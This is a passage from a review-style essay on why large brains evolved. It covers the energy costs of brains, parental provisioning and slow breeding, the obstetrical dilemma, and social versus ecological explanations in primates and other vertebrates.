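Isler and van Schaik take the argument further in a later review, *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*. If nearly every primate would gain from greater intelligence, most of the variation in relative brain size among living primates may come from differences in how well each species can avoid the costs. A small-brained monkey might have as much use for intelligence as a large-brained one but no good way to meet the costs of a larger brain.

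### Human and ape energy budgets

The expensive tissue hypothesis started from the belief that humans use no more energy than expected for their size. Herman Pontzer and colleagues tested this in 2016 by measuring the energy humans and apes use in daily life. Their subjects drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide, so the researchers could use the difference between the two rates to calculate how much carbon dioxide the body produced and therefore how much energy it used.

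In *Study*, Lewis reports a sample of 141 humans, 27 chimpanzees, 8 bonobos, 10 gorillas and 11 orangutans. After adjustment for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. A human brain is about 950 g heavier than a chimpanzee's, and at 11.2 watts per kilogram the extra tissue uses about 220 kcal a day. The extra 400 kcal would cover that and leave about 180 kcal a day for other things, such as having children more often than apes do.

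Aiello accepted the result and praised Pontzer's team for showing "for the first time that we do have a higher metabolic rate." Anatomy gives some independent support. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* reports that the base of the aorta, the main artery from the heart, is wider in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas after allowing for body mass. A wider aorta would be expected if the human heart pumps more blood to supply a body that uses more energy.

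*Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) compares how much energy primates and other mammals use at rest and, separately, in activity. The study divides each measurement by the value expected for a mammal of the same size, body fat and climate (mammals in warm places use less energy), so a value of 1 is average.

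| Group | At rest | In activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Lemurs and their relatives | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Monkeys | 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Chimpanzees | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Hadza hunter-gatherers (Tanzania) | 1.64 | 1.24 | 1.42 |

Monkeys and chimpanzees use an ordinary amount of energy in total, but more of it at rest and less in moving about. This fits the idea that their ancestors supported larger brains and longer lives partly by being less active. The Hadza are well above average in total, resting and activity energy use. Yegian and colleagues estimate that the larger human brain adds 200 to 300 kcal a day to resting energy use, close to the figure calculated from brain mass.

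Some of these numbers are uncertain. The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, but even if wild chimpanzees were 50 percent more active, their activity value would be only 0.74. The Hadza resting value comes from an equation based on body measurements. Resting energy also covers every organ, so a high value doesn't show that the energy goes to the brain. Still, five other human populations, from Siberian herders to Americans, also had totals well above 1.

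Using this much energy requires more food, and the body must also get rid of the heat it produces. Yegian and colleagues suggest that humans could raise their total energy use because they lost their fur and have ten times as many sweat glands as chimpanzees. Humans also use about half as much energy per kilogram as chimpanzees to walk the same distance.

Great apes may be unable to eat much more than they do. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that raw food supplies few calories per hour of feeding, and that the time available for feeding is limited. An ape with a very large body therefore has little energy left for more neurons. Humans get more calories per hour by hunting, cooking and sharing food.

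The human gut is small, so the 1995 organ comparison may describe a real reduction in the energy the gut uses. But that reduction is no longer needed to explain how humans fuel their brains, because their total energy use was not fixed.

### Which sources of energy have good support

Heldstab and colleagues reviewed the evidence across vertebrates. The table combines their findings with those of the studies above and the earlier work that Tsuboi and colleagues cite.

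| How the animal pays | Larger brains fit the prediction in | Little or no support in |
|---|---|---|
| Richer diet | Primates, bats, rodents, insect-eating mammals, rabbits and hares | |
| Steadier food supply | Mammals, amphibians | |
| Higher resting energy use | Placental mammals, especially primates; electric fishes | Birds, bats, marsupials |
| Smaller gut | Guppies, cichlids, frogs and toads | Birds, bats, primates, mammals generally |
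| Weaker immune response | Guppies, bats | Birds, rodents |
| Smaller testes | Bats | Other mammals |
| Less body fat | Mammals generally | Primates |
| Less costly movement | Birds, bats | |
| Slower or less frequent reproduction | Mammals, birds, amphibians, fish | |

There is strong evidence that a better food supply helps mammals meet the energy cost of a larger brain. The evidence from steady food supplies is more informative than the evidence from rich diets, because finding rich food may itself require intelligence. Mammals in strongly seasonal places tend to have smaller brains, as do mammals that hibernate. If lean seasons mainly favoured clever animals, mammals in seasonal places should have larger brains instead. The simplest explanation is that these mammals can't supply a larger brain with enough energy all year.

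The evidence that larger brains come with smaller guts is strongest in cold-blooded animals. In breeding experiments, guppies bred for larger brains developed smaller guts, as Scientific American reports. Comparative studies of birds and mammals give little support for this trade-off as a general rule. The link between larger brains and lower energy use for movement is clearest in animals that fly. Migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that stay put, and species that migrate further tend to have smaller brains. Bat species with narrow wings, which reduce the energy needed for flight, have larger brains than species with broad wings.

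Slower reproduction is supported in more groups of vertebrates than any other source of energy for a larger brain, and it reduces fitness most directly. Large-brained species tend to live longer, which gives them more years to breed. But Heldstab and colleagues conclude that the extra years often don't make up for starting to breed later and having young less often, so these species' maximum population growth rate is usually lower.

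## Growing a large brain: parental care, slow development and birth

Large-brained animals start breeding late partly because they have to grow the brain first. An adult can use its intelligence to find the extra food its brain needs, but a young animal has to fuel its brain before that brain is much help to it. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem and argue that parents solve it by supplying the energy.

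### Fuelling an unfinished brain

A young mammal's brain reaches nearly full size well before its body does, so it takes a larger share of the animal's energy than it will in adulthood. Each gram of brain also uses more energy than in an adult, because a developing brain makes huge numbers of connections and then removes many of them. The animal also has to practise through play, which uses a lot of energy, and primates whose brains grow more after birth play more.

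Meanwhile, the young animal is bad at feeding itself. Many young mammals can recognise food and handle simpler foods by about weaning, when the brain has nearly finished growing, but they master harder skills such as tool use later. They are also smaller and less experienced than adults, who may push them into poorer feeding areas.

The problem gets worse as the brain gets larger. Suppose a young animal can find 60 kcal of food a day but needs 20 for its brain and 50 for the rest of its body, leaving it 10 kcal short. If its brain used twice as much energy, it would be 30 kcal short and would starve long before it became an adult clever enough to find 150 kcal a day.

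Parents can supply the energy that their young need to grow a large brain but cannot get for themselves. Van Schaik and colleagues define parental provisioning as all the energy that parents put into their young, directly through eggs, pregnancy, milk and food, or indirectly by carrying them and keeping them warm. They argue that longer provisioning allowed some lineages to evolve larger brains, and that provisioning and brain size then increased together.

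Brain growth fits this account. While parents supply the energy, brain and body grow almost in proportion, so an animal that doubles its weight nearly doubles its brain. Once a young mammal has to feed itself, a doubling of body weight adds only about 15 percent to the brain. The same is true of altricial birds, which hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food. Precocial birds, which hatch well developed and find their own food, still have much of their brain left to grow. Their brains grow more slowly after hatching than those of altricial birds and end up smaller for their body size. However, parents may stop feeding their young because the brain is nearly complete, rather than brain growth slowing because the feeding stops.

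Robert Martin's maternal energy hypothesis, an older version of the idea, focused on the energy that a mother passes to her embryo. Precocial chicks hatch with much more developed brains than altricial chicks, so the hypothesis implies that they should also have larger brains as adults, but they don't. Counting the food that parents bring after hatching resolves this mismatch.

Michael Griesser and colleagues found that, among 1,176 bird species, those that provision their young for longer have larger adult brains. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* confirms the contrast between altricial and highly precocial species in a sample of 1,886. When Griesser's team controlled for provisioning, brain size's links with group size and the length of social bonds almost disappeared, but its link with long-distance migration remained. Parental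 care may therefore explain some of what biologists had attributed to social life. Cause could run both ways, since finding food for a whole brood takes a capable parent. Van Schaik and colleagues expect this kind of feedback.

### Warm bodies and large young

A bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a typical cold-blooded vertebrate of the same body size. In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) tested whether large newborns and warm bodies could explain this difference. They analysed newborn size in 2,580 species and body temperature in 1,059, correcting for shared ancestry.

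The table shows how strongly newborn mass is related to adult brain mass in each group, for adults of the same body mass. A value of 0.3 means that when newborn mass rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much species typically differ), adult brain mass rises by 0.3 standard deviations. All masses are on logarithmic scales.

| Group | Effect of newborn mass | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
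| Birds | 0.341 | 0.281 to 0.400 |
| Mammals | 0.286 | 0.245 to 0.330 |
| Sharks, rays and their relatives | 0.183 | 0.075 to 0.286 |
| Reptiles | 0.082 | −0.003 to 0.173 |
| Amphibians | 0.056 | −0.050 to 0.162 |
| Ray-finned fishes | 0.014 | −0.036 to 0.067 |

The effect is clear only in the three groups with the largest brains. Caring for eggs also seems to matter. Larger newborns were associated with larger brains among reptiles and amphibians that guard their eggs and ray-finned fishes that carry them, but not among cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs.

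When a cold-blooded animal cools, its body's total energy use falls a lot, but its brain's energy use falls much less, so the brain takes a larger share of the animal's energy. The brain also works less well when it is colder.

Newborn size and body temperature also strengthened each other's effects on brain size. In the combined analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in newborn mass was associated with an increase in brain mass of 0.23 standard deviations at average body temperature, 0.34 in animals one standard deviation warmer, and 0.12 in animals one standard deviation colder. The weaker effect in colder animals may explain why hagfishes and coelacanths have small brains even though their young are remarkably large at hatching.

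Gillooly and McCoy (2014) found in *Brain size varies with temperature in vertebrates* that brain size rises with temperature, and suggested that warm animals' faster metabolism can supply more energy to the brain. Song and colleagues later tested this explanation in 177 birds and 240 mammals and found no direct effect of resting metabolic rate on brain size after allowing for body temperature and newborn size. Earlier studies linking larger brains to higher resting metabolic rates in placental mammals had not allowed for body temperature, so that link now looks less certain.

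The temperature data are weakest for fish, because Song and colleagues had to use water temperature instead of body temperature, and some sharks can be up to 20°C warmer than the sea around them. Within single groups, the relationship with temperature was statistically clear only in birds, mammals, and sharks and their relatives.

Body temperature also helps explain differences in brain size among amphibians and reptiles. *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?* (Song, Griesser and colleagues, 2023) had a main sample of 48 amphibians and 105 reptiles. Among species active by day, which can warm themselves in the sun, a body temperature 10°C higher was associated with a brain roughly 17 percent heavier. Among nocturnal species, it was associated with a brain about 24 percent lighter, perhaps because staying warm at night takes an animal's own energy.

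Seasonal food shortages had no detectable effect on brain size in a larger sample of 350 amphibians and reptiles. This was unexpected, because mammals that face lean seasons tend to have smaller brains. An earlier study had found smaller brains in frogs from seasonal places, but it couldn't separate the effects of scarce food and cold weather. One explanation for the new result is that cold-blooded animals slow down in lean seasons, so their energy needs fall along with their food supply. Another is that the measure of food was too crude, since Song and colleagues estimated it from satellite measurements of how green the landscape was, not from what the animals ate.

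### The human childhood

Humans are warm-blooded, have large babies and feed them for years. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) estimated how much energy the developing brain needs by combining existing PET measurements of glucose uptake with MRI measurements of brain volume.

Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's share of the body's energy use peaks in childhood. At birth, the brain's glucose use is equivalent to 52.5 percent of resting energy in boys and 59.8 percent in girls, and in childhood it peaks at 66.3 and 65.0 percent. The peak is about 43 to 44 percent of all the energy a child uses in a day. Researchers had thought that the brain's demands were greatest at birth, when it is largest relative to the body. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives older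 figures of 87 percent of resting energy for a newborn and 44 percent for a five-year-old.

A five-year-old's brain uses about twice as much glucose as an adult's, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). Kuzawa attributes this to the number of connections between neurons, which peaks at about that age.

Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when the brain uses its largest share of the body's energy. Weight gain slows in proportion as that share rises after birth, then speeds up again as it falls later in childhood, until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that the body has to grow slowly to free energy for the brain. The close match in timing is good evidence for a trade-off, but it comes from a single species. A small child is also easier to feed than a large one, which could favour slow growth however much energy the brain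 uses.

Slow growth delays reproduction and leaves children dependent on food from others for many years. A mother who had to supply all of this food herself would need long gaps between births.

### When breeding becomes too slow

There is a point at which slow breeding would make a species die out. A population stays the same size if each adult female leaves, on average, one daughter who survives to adulthood:

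surviving daughters = (breeding years / years between births) × 1/2 × share of young that survive

The half is there because about half of all young are female. Consider an imaginary ape whose females breed for an average of 20 years, give birth every 5 years and see half of their young reach adulthood:

(20 / 5) × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1

This population just replaces itself. Now let a larger brain delay the first birth by 2 years and stretch the gap between births to 6:

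(18 / 6) × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75

Each generation is a quarter smaller than the one before, so after ten generations only about 6 percent of the population is left. Even if a brain this large were very useful to each ape that had one, the population could not sustain it.

Isler and van Schaik call this limit the "gray ceiling". According to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, they place it at about 700 g for apes whose mothers raise their young alone. All known skulls of *Homo naledi*, a small-brained extinct relative of humans, fall below the ceiling, while *Homo ergaster*, at just over 800 cubic centimetres, was already above it. No living ape except humans has an average brain as large as 700 g, so the exact figure is an extrapolation.

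Help with raising the young can increase the brain size a species can sustain. If relatives fed the larger-brained apes' young and the gap between births fell to 4 years, each female would leave 1.125 surviving daughters and the population would grow. Humans seem to have evolved a similar arrangement. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how fathers and relatives past reproductive age support mothers and children, and reports that humans have shorter gaps between births than chimpanzees. Adult death rates are also lower among hunter-gatherers than among chimpanzees. Human populations can therefore grow faster than chimpanzee populations, despite the long childhood.

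*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues that shared care came first and made larger brains possible. Evidence from other mammals gives this some support. Van Schaik and colleagues report that mammals with more help from fathers and others have larger brains. Help from fathers has a stronger effect than help from others, perhaps because a mother can rely on it, while the number of other helpers varies.

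*Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* points out that this relationship doesn't hold in primates. Marmosets and tamarins are the only other primates in which helpers regularly raise the young, and they have relatively small brains and the highest reproductive output of any primate. This is a strong objection to the claim that helpers lead to large brains. It is a weaker objection to the claim that helpers make large brains possible by supplying extra energy, since a species can also use that energy to have more young, as marmosets do.

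### Does a larger brain lengthen life?

The imaginary apes could also avoid extinction by surviving better. With 6 years between births, they would replace themselves if females bred for 24 years instead of 18, or if two-thirds of the young reached adulthood instead of half. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains improve survival because they let an animal change its behaviour when conditions turn bad, for example by switching foods.

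Large-brained species tend to live longer in most groups of mammals and in birds and frogs, though not in reptiles. *Why big brains?* reports that primates with larger brains have longer maximum lifespans, as well as longer pregnancies and later weaning. But a long life could also favour a large brain, because an animal that lives for decades has more time to make up for the resources used to grow one.

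Better evidence comes from animals that people have released in unfamiliar places. Among mammals, birds, and reptiles and amphibians, species with larger brains are more likely to survive there. Their large brains evolved before the release, so surviving there can't have caused them, but these species may also differ from the less successful ones in other ways. Primates and birds with larger brains also have more stable populations.

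Much less is known about whether large brains help the young survive. Van Schaik and colleagues mention a preliminary, unpublished analysis of 18 primate species in which the young of larger-brained species were more likely to reach breeding age, even though they took longer to do so. They attribute this to parental care, since the young animals would not yet have most of the skills their brains would later provide. If the result holds up, the higher survival of the young would partly make up for slow breeding. In many groups, the extra years of adult life alone don't seem to be enough to make up for it.

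Burkart and colleagues are sceptical that bad periods can drive the evolution of general intelligence. They argue that large brains evolve only in species that already live slowly and survive well, which rules out animals that face heavy predation. Octopuses are an exception. Most live alone, die young and have many predators, yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate. They use tools, play and can recognise individual humans, although they have no opportunity to learn from others.

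Octopuses have thousands of young, and nearly all of them can die without the population shrinking. The limits that slow breeding places on apes therefore hardly apply to octopuses, even though their lives are short and dangerous. Octopuses are good evidence that flexible behaviour can evolve without slow breeding or long parental care, but they give little support to the idea that a large brain lengthens life. We also can't estimate from one unusual lineage how often fast-breeding animals would evolve intelligence.

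### The obstetrical dilemma

A mammal's brain grows partly before birth, so the baby's head must fit through the birth canal. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that in humans, walking on two legs favoured a compact pelvis, which narrowed the birth canal, while selection for intelligence favoured a larger head. This conflict is now called the obstetrical dilemma. Washburn thought humans had solved it by giving birth at an earlier stage of development, which would explain why human babies are so helpless.

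Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, discusses a model by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd that adds a feedback loop to this explanation. Helpless babies need intelligent parents, intelligent parents have large-brained babies, and large-brained babies have to be born even earlier and more helpless. Brain size could therefore keep increasing, but the model can also lead to small brains and long pregnancies. Nelson finds the two outcomes about equally likely when the starting point resembles an early human relative with a 365 cubic centimetre brain.

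Human pregnancy is longer than expected for a primate of our size. It typically lasts 38 weeks, compared with about 32 to 34 in chimpanzees and 37 in gorillas. A human newborn's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, roughly a third of its adult size, while a newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 40 percent of its adult size.

The share of brain growth completed before birth may be lower in humans mainly because the adult brain became so large. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* reports that primates that quickly evolved larger adult brains also tended to evolve a lower share of brain growth before birth, with a correlation of −0.48. The correlation weakens to −0.24 without extreme cases such as humans. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because the share is calculated by dividing by adult brain size.

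The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth proposes that the mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, sets the time of birth. A fetus needs energy at an accelerating rate, and by about nine months its needs bring the mother close to the highest rate of energy use she can sustain. After birth, the baby grows more slowly relative to the energy she can supply. Her proposal explains why pregnancy ends when it does without assuming that humans are born early. It doesn't explain why labour so often becomes obstructed, and a mother could reach the limits of both her energy supply and her pelvis at around the same time.

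### Evidence from pelvises and genes

Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, tested the supposed trade-offs with scans and genetic data from 31,115 people in the UK Biobank, a medical database. They trained a computer model to measure seven features of the pelvis, compared the measurements with health records, and looked for genes that influence these features. Genetic differences accounted for about 32 to 48 percent of the variation in pelvic proportions.

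Childbirth seems to favour a wider birth canal. Women with genes for a narrower canal were more likely to have had an emergency caesarean. In separate Finnish data, genes for a wider canal were associated with less labour obstruction due to the mother's pelvis (genetic correlation −0.4). They were not associated with obstruction caused by the baby's position, which is what one would expect if the effect came from the size of the canal.

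The evidence that walking favours a narrower birth canal is weaker. People with larger canals reported walking slightly more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip, but they had less back pain and less arthritis of the knee. The original hypothesis was about how much energy walking uses, and Xu and colleagues had no data on that.

A different advantage of a narrower canal may be better support for the internal organs. The muscles and tissues at the base of the pelvis hold these organs up, and a wider opening gives them more to support. A wider pelvic inlet raised the odds of genital prolapse, in which organs slip out of place (odds ratio 1.21, where 1 would mean no difference). The link with incontinence was weaker and narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. These disorders usually appear after a first birth, but they could still reduce fitness by making another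 child less likely.

Most of these effects are small. They were also measured in people aged 40 to 80 with modern medical care, so it is hard to say how strongly the same differences would have affected reproduction in the past. Still, the results support a trade-off in the width of the birth canal, even if walking is only part of the reason for it.

Xu and colleagues found no link between pelvic proportions and the length of pregnancy, but they found that genes for a wider head tend to occur with genes for a wider pelvic inlet (correlation 0.22). If large-headed babies more often have wide-hipped mothers, a population can evolve larger heads with less obstruction during birth.

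Some other primates also have a tight fit at birth, although they don't walk upright. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborn heads with mothers' pelvises in 29 species. Earlier comparisons had used measurements designed for humans, which overestimated the space in other primates by 11 percent on average. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but several monkeys and bushbabies have a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head is 1.92 times the size of the pelvic opening.

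Squirrel monkeys are born face first, which presents a smaller part of the head, and the mother's pelvic ligaments relax enough during labour to double the area of the opening. Even so, 16 percent of infants in one captive colony were stillborn. Japanese macaques also have a fairly tight fit between the infant's head and the mother's pelvis, yet researchers who monitored births among 281 of them over 27 years recorded no deaths that they could link to birth. The size of the bones is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous birth is.

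Birth limits the size of a newborn's head much more directly than it limits the adult brain. A human brain that measures 400 cubic centimetres at birth and 1,200 in adulthood does two-thirds of its growth outside the womb. Another 120 cubic centimetres of growth after birth could make the adult brain 10 percent larger with no change to the pelvis, provided that someone could feed the child for long enough.

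## What larger brains are for: social, ecological and cultural explanations

Natural selection favors feeding a child through years of brain growth only if the finished brain helps its owner leave more offspring. Some biologists think a larger brain does this mainly by helping an animal find and process food. Others think it mainly helps the animal deal with its own group, whose members can be both rivals and allies, or learn skills from other animals.

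### The social brain hypothesis

According to the social brain hypothesis, the demands of group life drove the evolution of large brains, above all in primates. Its best-known advocate, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, argues in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998) that an organ that uses so much energy won't evolve just because an animal can supply it, so large brains must bring a strong benefit. Difficult ways of feeding, such as extracting termites from a mound, might explain the brains of a few species, but even primates that eat leaves have larger brains for their size than other mammals.

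Living in a group helps protect a primate from predators, but it also means harassment and competition for food. Primates cope by forming alliances, which they maintain by grooming each other. To use alliances well, an animal has to keep track of who supports whom, and the number of possible relationships rises much faster than the size of the group:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

A group of 10 contains 45 pairs, and a group of 20 contains 190.

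Dunbar tested the idea on the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, which makes up 50 to 80 percent of the brain in primates. His measure is the neocortex ratio:

neocortex ratio = volume of neocortex / volume of the rest of the brain

If the neocortex makes up 75 percent of a brain, the ratio is 3. This measure avoids the problems of comparing the brain with the body.

Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups. He found no relationship between the neocortex and his ecological measures, which included the share of fruit in the diet and the size of the area a species ranges over. In a later paper, he corrected for shared ancestry in 24 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, and found that group size rises with the neocortex ratio to the power 3.83. A 10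 percent higher ratio predicts a group about 44 percent larger (1.1^3.83 = 1.44). The relationship accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in group size.

Dunbar proposes that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can follow at once. A group that grows past that limit becomes unstable and starts to break up. A species that needs larger groups to survive in a new habitat therefore has to evolve a larger neocortex first. His data suggest that the limit applies mainly to relationships within small grooming cliques, which join to form larger groups, so an animal probably doesn't have to track all 190 pairs in a group of 20.

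Dunbar considers several abilities that might limit group size. Recognising others by sight is unlikely to be the limit, because group size is more closely related to the rest of the neocortex than to its main visual area. Memory for faces also seems unlikely, at least in humans, who can put names to around 2,000 faces, while the primate trend predicts a human group of only about 150. He concludes that the hard part is working out what relationships imply, for example whether an ally will help against a particular rival.

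The figure of 150, known as Dunbar's number, is less well supported than its fame suggests. *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* reports that several later studies found no significant relationship between group size and the neocortex, and that most of the studies used the same brain measurements. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used its own measurements.

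### Deception and counter-deception

An earlier social explanation, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, puts more weight on rivalry. Nicholas Humphrey proposed it in 1976, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed it in the 1980s. Suppose a monkey finds some fruit and walks past it so that a stronger monkey won't notice. If the stronger monkey sees through the trick, it gets the fruit. Selection then favours monkeys with better tricks, and in turn rivals that can see through those. Finding fruit doesn't get harder as monkeys get smarter, but outwitting rivals does, so rivalry could in principle keep driving brain size up long after foraging has stopped.

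Some evidence fits the social explanation. Dunbar reports that primates with a larger neocortex deceive each other more often, even after allowing for how much researchers have watched each species. A male's rank also has less effect on his mating success in these species, possibly because low-ranking males use alliances and female choice to mate despite stronger rivals.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that rivalry doesn't explain why primates stay together. Hoofed mammals that gather on rich pasture have plenty of chances to exploit each other, yet they haven't evolved Machiavellian behaviour or especially large brains. Deception also tends to break groups up. Dunbar and Shultz argue that primates need groups for protection, and that a large brain helps them hold a group together despite its internal conflicts.

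### Diet or group life?

The ecological explanation has regained support since Dunbar's early papers. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared whole-brain size across more than 140 primate species. After correcting for body size and shared ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters, while several measures of social life, including group size, didn't predict brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien explains that the species with larger brains have richer diets, which include fruit, animal protein or both.

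Eating fruit could favour large brains either because fruit is hard to find or because it supplies the energy that large brains need. Dunbar and Shultz prefer the second explanation. They regard diet as a constraint that a species has to overcome, and group life as the reason for overcoming it. They support this with path analysis, a statistical method for comparing possible chains of cause and effect. In their preferred chain, the risk of predators favours larger groups, larger groups favour better social skills, and those skills require a larger neocortex, which in turn requires better food. The distinction is sensible, but the analysis relies on correlations between living species, so it can't establish that the causes ran in this order.

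Some researchers argue that many tests of the social brain hypothesis are biased against it. Apes seem to need more neocortex than monkeys to live in groups of the same size, so fitting a single line to both makes the relationship between neocortex size and group size look weaker than it is. Group size is also only a rough measure of social life. Female baboons with more social partners live longer and have more young, which is better evidence that social skills are useful. Separating apes from monkeys is reasonable, but it gives researchers some freedom to choose whichever sets of species fit best.

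Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found support for both the ecological and social explanations. Most earlier comparisons had assumed that brain size adjusts immediately when a species changes its diet or social life. Grabowski and colleagues allowed for a delay, since a lineage that has only recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's. In their sample of 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after controlling for body size.

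The estimated effects build up over the 73 million years covered by the primate family tree. A lineage that spent all of that time in groups where several males mate with several females would end up with a brain about three times as large, for the same body size, as one that stayed solitary with each male's range covering those of several females. Switching to a diet of leaves would cut the group-living lineage's brain size by about half, although the uncertainty in that estimate is nearly as large as the effect. Real differences are much smaller because few lineages have kept the same habits for so long.

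Group size itself had a slightly negative effect, which came from lemurs and their relatives. The type of group therefore seems to matter more than its size, but the effect of group type depends on what else is in the analysis. Among monkeys and apes, living with a single breeding male was associated with the fastest brain growth when the model included diet. When the model left diet out, brain growth was slower in these groups than in groups with several breeding males.

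Grabowski and colleagues think that leaf-eaters evolved smaller brains, rather than that fruit-eaters evolved larger ones. They attribute this to the trade-off between gut and brain proposed by the expensive tissue hypothesis, although Navarrete's organ weights don't support that trade-off in primates. They also mention that the ancestors of these species may have evolved large brains to find fruit, and that those that switched to leaves no longer needed them.

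Other recent studies also find some support for both ecological and social explanations. In *Why big brains?*, all the best models of primate brain size include a measure of diet, but two measures of social life are also linked to brain size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* compares daily travel distance, a rough measure of how hard foraging is, with population density, a rough measure of social demands. The two were about equally important for the size of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, but travel distance mattered more for the size of the whole brain. The relative importance of foraging and social life may therefore depend partly on which part of the brain a study measures. The 44 studies reviewed in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* use many different measures of both brains and social life.

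The social brain hypothesis fits the evidence less well outside primates. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports on African mole-rats, which range from solitary species to some of the most social mammals. These species all live underground in similar ways, which removes many of the other differences that complicate comparisons. The solitary species tended to have larger brains and more neurons in the forebrain, although they also had larger bodies. The neocortex ratio, which depends less directly on body size, fell as group size increased.

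Dunbar and Shultz don't expect species that live in larger groups to have larger brains, except among monkeys and apes. In other mammals and birds, they argue, the demanding part of social life is coordinating with a long-term mate. But *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* reports that the effects of social bonds in birds contradicted the social brain hypothesis, while how a species forages had a clear effect. Social life may explain a good part of the variation among monkeys and apes, but it doesn't seem to explain large brains in general.

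### Building a human brain in a model

Comparisons between species can't easily explain why one lineage ended up with a brain of about 1.3 kg. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, approached this with a mathematical model that starts from the energy costs of human tissue and calculates which brain and body sizes would evolve. The model works as follows:

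1. Each individual is a female whose body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. She uses energy to maintain all three, and her genes determine how she divides the rest between their growth at each age.
2. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills.
3. Skills help her overcome challenges and so obtain more energy. While she is young, her mother supplies some energy when she fails.
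4. Reproductive tissue produces offspring. A new way of dividing energy spreads if it leads to more offspring over a lifetime, and evolution stops when no alternative does better.

González-Forero and Gardner varied the shares of four types of challenge to find the mix that best reproduced the adult brain and body size of modern human females.

| Challenge | Example | Best-fitting share | Usual effect on brain size |
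|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Between groups | Two partners against two others | 10% | Usually smaller |
| Between individuals | Outwitting one rival | 0% | Larger or smaller |

The best-fitting mix of challenges produced a brain of 1.28 kg, close to the 1.31 kg observed. In the model, cooperation reduces brain size because a female can rely on her partner's skills instead of using energy to maintain her own. Its 30 percent share of the mix therefore doesn't mean that it caused 30 percent of human brain growth. Ecological challenges alone produce brains and bodies about as large as a Neanderthal's, and adding cooperation and competition between groups reduces them to modern human size.

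### Why rivalry failed to produce a human brain

The result for competition between individuals is surprising, since an arms race seems an obvious way to get a very large brain. It follows from how the model calculates success:

share of challenges won = c / (c + d)

Here c is the female's competence, which rises with her skill, and d is the difficulty of the challenge. For an ecological challenge, d does not change as brains evolve. If c is 3 and d is 1, she succeeds 75 percent of the time. If a larger brain doubles her competence to 6, she succeeds 86 percent of the time, and she keeps that gain even after every other female has evolved the same brain.

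In a contest with another female, d is the rival's competence. Two females with a competence of 3 each win half the time. A mutant with a competence of 6 wins two-thirds of her contests, so her genes spread. Once every female has a competence of 6, each wins half the time again, but all of them have larger brains that need more energy.

Competition makes energy harder to obtain, which leaves less for growing the body. Depending on how quickly the benefits of extra skill diminish, the model produces either smaller brains or very large brains on bodies smaller than a human's. If contests are common enough, growing a brain stops being worthwhile, and females do better by reproducing early. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), a commentary on the study, also argues that gains in skill bring less and less extra energy when competitors are improving too.

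This is a good argument against the idea that competition for food alone produced the human brain, but the model leaves out other benefits of social life. All its individuals are female, so males can't use intelligence to compete for mates. The death rate is also fixed, so living in a group can't protect anyone from predators, which Dunbar considers the main reason for living in groups. The model therefore tests social skills only as a way to get energy.

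The finding that ecology matters most is also somewhat circular. The model has nine values that researchers can't measure well, including how much energy memory uses and how much skill helps. González-Forero and Gardner chose them from within reasonable ranges so that the model would match human growth when every challenge was ecological. The later search over other mixes of challenges therefore began with values that already suited an ecological explanation. A fairer test would tune the values separately for each explanation and then compare how well the explanations fit.

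### Brain growth without direct selection

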